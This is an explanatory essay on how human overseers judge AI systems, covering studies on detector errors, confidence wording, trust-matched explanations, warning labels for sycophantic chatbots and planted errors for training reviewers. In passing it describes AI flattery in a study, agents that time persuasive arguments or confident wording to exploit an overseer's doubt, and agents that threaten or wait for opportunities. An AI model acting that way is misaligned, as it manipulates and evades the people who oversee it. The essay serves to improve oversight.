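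People may do worse with an aid than without it when the aid's reliability is below about 70% to 75%, according to work by Wickens and Dixon cited in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*.

### How people judge a detector's mistakes

Researchers disagree about whether false alarms or misses damage trust more. In their research on pharmacists, Kim and colleagues report that false alarms usually damage trust less than misses do. Müller (2025), in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, cites several older experiments, including one by Dixon and colleagues, in which false alarms damaged it more.

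Müller ran three experiments of her own, each with 33 laypeople. They watched short image sequences of people near railway tracks, in which an AI had supposedly highlighted everyone it detected. (Müller placed the highlights by hand.) They then rated how well the AI had done its job, from 0 to 100:

| What the AI did | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made no mistakes | 95.0 | 95.1 | 95.8 |
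| Missed people who were harder to see | 66.2 | 65.3 | 71.5 |
| Missed people in plain sight | 53.9 | – | – |
| Highlighted an object as a person | – | 78.8 | – |
| Missed people and highlighted an object | – | – | 65.1 |

Misses lowered the AI's ratings more than false alarms did. The ratings for misses were almost the same whether or not the AI raised false alarms in other sequences. When both mistakes occurred in the same sequence, the false alarm lowered the rating by only about 6 more points, compared with about 16 when it was the only mistake. Someone who has already marked an AI down for one fault may therefore give too little weight to the next.

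Where the missed person stood affected the ratings most. Ratings averaged 36 to 45 when the AI missed someone on the tracks right in front of the train, and 80 to 85 when it missed someone far away and off the tracks. Participants knew that the AI's only job was to detect people and that it couldn't assess danger. When Müller compared only mistakes farther from the train and outside its path, people rated misses no lower than false alarms. Researchers may therefore disagree partly because the consequences of a miss differ between the settings they study. Müller also points out that the older experiments mostly used difficult detection tasks, whereas her participants could easily see what the AI had got wrong.

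A dangerous miss is a good reason to act quickly, but a poor measure of how well a monitor works. An engineer who judges her monitor by the most alarming thing it missed might replace it with a worse one that has so far missed only trivial things.

The way Müller asked for ratings also affected the scores. When the AI had missed people in plain sight, participants gave the whole sequence an average of 53.9 points, but they gave its ten images an average of 69.0 when rating them separately. They also gave no extra credit for difficult detections, because many started from full marks and only subtracted. Müller suggests using a scale with a neutral midpoint, or separate ratings for good and bad performance. An organisation could easily adopt either, which would let its overseers record when a system had done unusually well.

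### Wording that matches the model's confidence

Language models often have better information about when they are wrong than their users do. When a model answers a multiple-choice question, it assigns a probability to each option. Researchers can use these probabilities to measure its confidence, but users don't normally see them. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people in the United States answers with explanations from three models that are now old, and asked how likely each answer was to be right.

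Discrimination here means how often a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. The models' own confidence scored between 75% and 78%. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only 59% or 60%, and they generally overestimated the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

In a second experiment, people read explanations that varied in length and described the model as "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". Their confidence closely followed this wording. It also rose with the length of the explanation, although longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

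Steyvers and colleagues assigned the wording without regard to the model's real confidence. To simulate honest wording, they later selected only the cases where the wording happened to match the model's confidence. In those cases, people's confidence was closer to the models' true accuracy, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A general warning to be careful would not produce this gain in discrimination.

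People's own answers did not become more accurate. On the multiple-choice questions, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, whereas the model had been right on 39% of those questions. People can know that an answer is doubtful without knowing a better one. But an overseer may not need a better answer, because she can hold back a doubtful output until someone has checked it.

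No participant saw wording that consistently matched a measured probability, so it is unclear how people would respond to it over weeks of use. The method also depends on someone tying the words to that probability, because an agent that chose for itself when to write "I am sure" could do so however likely it was to be right.

### Explanations and pauses at the right moment

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tried giving people different help depending on how much they trusted the AI at that moment. Each participant worked through 30 problems. For each problem, they gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer and stated confidence, made a final decision, learned the correct answer, and then rated their trust in the AI out of 10. Laypeople answered school science questions, and doctors diagnosed invented patients.

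In signal detection terms, the doctors' threshold for accepting the AI's diagnoses moved with their trust. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower, and rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

Srinivasan and Thomason tried to counteract this. The AI gave an argument for its answer when trust was below 5, and reasons the answer might be wrong when trust was above 8. They judged the result by adding the share of wrong answers people accepted to the share of right answers people rejected. This total helps detect mere suspicion, which lowers the first share but raises the second. For the engineer, the total would be 66% both before and after her manager's warning, and 32% after the useful test.

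Most of these experiments used a simulated AI. In one that used a real language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, on the science questions, the results at moments of low or high trust were as follows:

| | No extra help | Help matched to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers rejected when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong answers accepted when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Total of both rates, at low and high trust | 83.5% | 68.2% |
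| Final decisions that were correct | 58.4% | 67.8% |

The total fell, so people had become more discriminating. Each group had only 30 people, but the experiments with the simulated AI had results in the same direction. Explanations that appeared with every answer generally helped less, so timing seems to matter. Constant arguments in the AI's favour even reduced the doctors' accuracy.

Pauses had mixed results. Making people wait ten seconds after they saw the AI's answer reduced over-reliance when trust was high, but showing a ten-second message that the AI was "thinking" before its answer did little when trust was low. People may benefit from a delay only if they have an answer to think about, but the different levels of trust could also explain the results. Delay may also explain some of the benefit of the supporting arguments, since people who saw one had to wait 15 seconds before deciding.

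To use this method, someone has to know how much the overseer trusts the AI. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate it from the record of each person's session, but their best estimate correlated only moderately (0.51) with the trust people reported. Letting the agent choose when to argue its case would also be unwise, because an untrustworthy agent would gain most by doing so just when the overseer began to doubt it. Separate software could impose the pause without giving the agent that opportunity.

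### Warning labels on flattering chatbots

Warning labels are much simpler, and lawmakers have considered requiring them on chatbots. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested three labels in a preregistered experiment with 2,610 people. Each person discussed a real conflict from their life with a chatbot instructed to treat their actions as justified.

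One label said only that the chatbot was AI, and it had no detectable effect. Another added that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong, and a third also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being. The effects of these two, in standard deviations compared with no label, were:

| Outcome | Warning about flattery | Warning about flattery and its harms |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morality | −0.18 | −0.16 |
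| Trust in its performance | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Belief that one was in the right | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Intention to repair the conflict | +0.06 | −0.01 |

The effects in the first three rows are statistically significant and those in the last two are not. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that labels change what people think of the chatbot but not how much it influences them, and warn that labels could give a false sense of protection.

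The contrast is less sharp than the title suggests. All the effects are small, and the change in people's belief that they were right (−0.09) is almost as large as the change in their trust in the chatbot's performance (−0.11). Given the margins of error, the effect on that belief could be as large as about 0.2. Every participant talked to a flattering chatbot, so the experiment can't show how much of the flattery's influence a label removed, or whether a label would also make people dismiss honest praise. It does show that labels like these offer little protection.

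Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may work by making people feel understood, and the labels didn't reduce that feeling. People may also accept that others are easily flattered but doubt that they themselves are.

### Training, planted failures and healthy distrust

Gaube and colleagues say that organisations must train their overseers, but also that nobody yet understands the conditions for effective oversight, so it is hard to say what the training should contain. General advice may not be enough. In an experiment by Puppart and Aru, cited by Ibrahim and colleagues, a short lesson in AI literacy did not reduce over-reliance on wrong recommendations from ChatGPT.

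Practice with feedback looks more promising. Participants in a study by Dissanayake and colleagues fixed more silent defects after learning how they had done. However, everyone received this feedback, so some of the improvement may have come from practice alone.

An organisation could provide such practice at work by planting errors among an agent's outputs. If the agent makes one serious error in 1,000 outputs and the engineer reviews 50 a day, she will encounter one about every 20 working days. Planting one error a day would add 20 more in that time, and her employer would know about each one. If she caught 12 of them, her hit rate would be about 60%. Her employer would also have to count the good outputs she rejected, because otherwise it might reward her for being suspicious.

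Some indirect evidence supports planting errors. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes research in which people caught more of a machine's failures when it failed more often, though still fewer than when they did the work by hand. Conklin and colleagues propose something similar for submarine crews who watch for cyberattacks. Their system would regularly make the operator review some cases that it could have handled automatically, but they haven't tested this design. But with planted errors, the engineer would see about 20 times as many errors as the agent really makes, so she might set her threshold for a much worse agent.

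Paaßen and colleagues define healthy distrust as a justified, careful stance towards some uses of AI. They argue that trust and distrust can exist side by side. An overseer might trust a system to do what its developers trained it for, and distrust it on anything else. This is more discriminating than general suspicion, but it is so far more a concept than a method, and they don't test whether anyone can teach it.

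In psychological research by Schul and colleagues, distrustful people did better than trusting ones in unusual situations, where routine strategies were less useful. But Mayo calls distrust a "double-edged sword" because it makes people doubt correct information as well as false information. The engineer has this problem after her manager's warning. Mayo recommends pausing to consider whether a claim is accurate before accepting or rejecting it, which fits the benefit of the ten-second pause. But this advice helps only people who know enough to judge the claim, and Paaßen and colleagues point out that people often turn to AI because they lack that knowledge.

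### When nobody learns the truth

Nearly all of these results concern accuracy. Researchers knew which answers were right, so they could fill in all four cells of the signal detection table. Srinivasan and Thomason's participants also learned the right answer after every problem, and the researchers acknowledge that most real settings don't provide this feedback. Srinivasan and Thomason measured trust only in the AI's performance, not in its morality.

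An overseer at work gets much less feedback. Over a month, the engineer might approve 960 of her agent's requests, block 40, and notice that three of the approved actions caused damage. She can't tell how many of the blocked actions would have been harmless, or how many other approved actions did damage she hasn't discovered. She may become more suspicious because the only mistakes she sees are harmful actions she approved. If the damage stays hidden, she may become too relaxed.

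Intentions are harder still to judge, because even a complete record of outcomes may not reveal them. A harmless action could come from a trustworthy agent or from one waiting for a better opportunity. If the engineer shuts an agent down after it makes a threat, she will never learn whether it meant to carry the threat out. The wording that Steyvers and colleagues studied worked because the model's confidence was related to whether its answers were right. Developers would need a comparable measure of a model's intentions, tested on cases where they already knew the truth, before they could label its promises the same way.

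The engineer can avoid some of this difficulty by judging conduct that she can check. She can see from her log whether the agent asked before deleting a file, even if she can't see why. Evaluators could also practise on a mixture of ordinary models and models deliberately trained to deceive. They could then check their judgements against the known answers and count their false alarms as well as their correct detections. But what they learned would apply to real cases only if models trained to deceive behave like models that became deceptive by accident.
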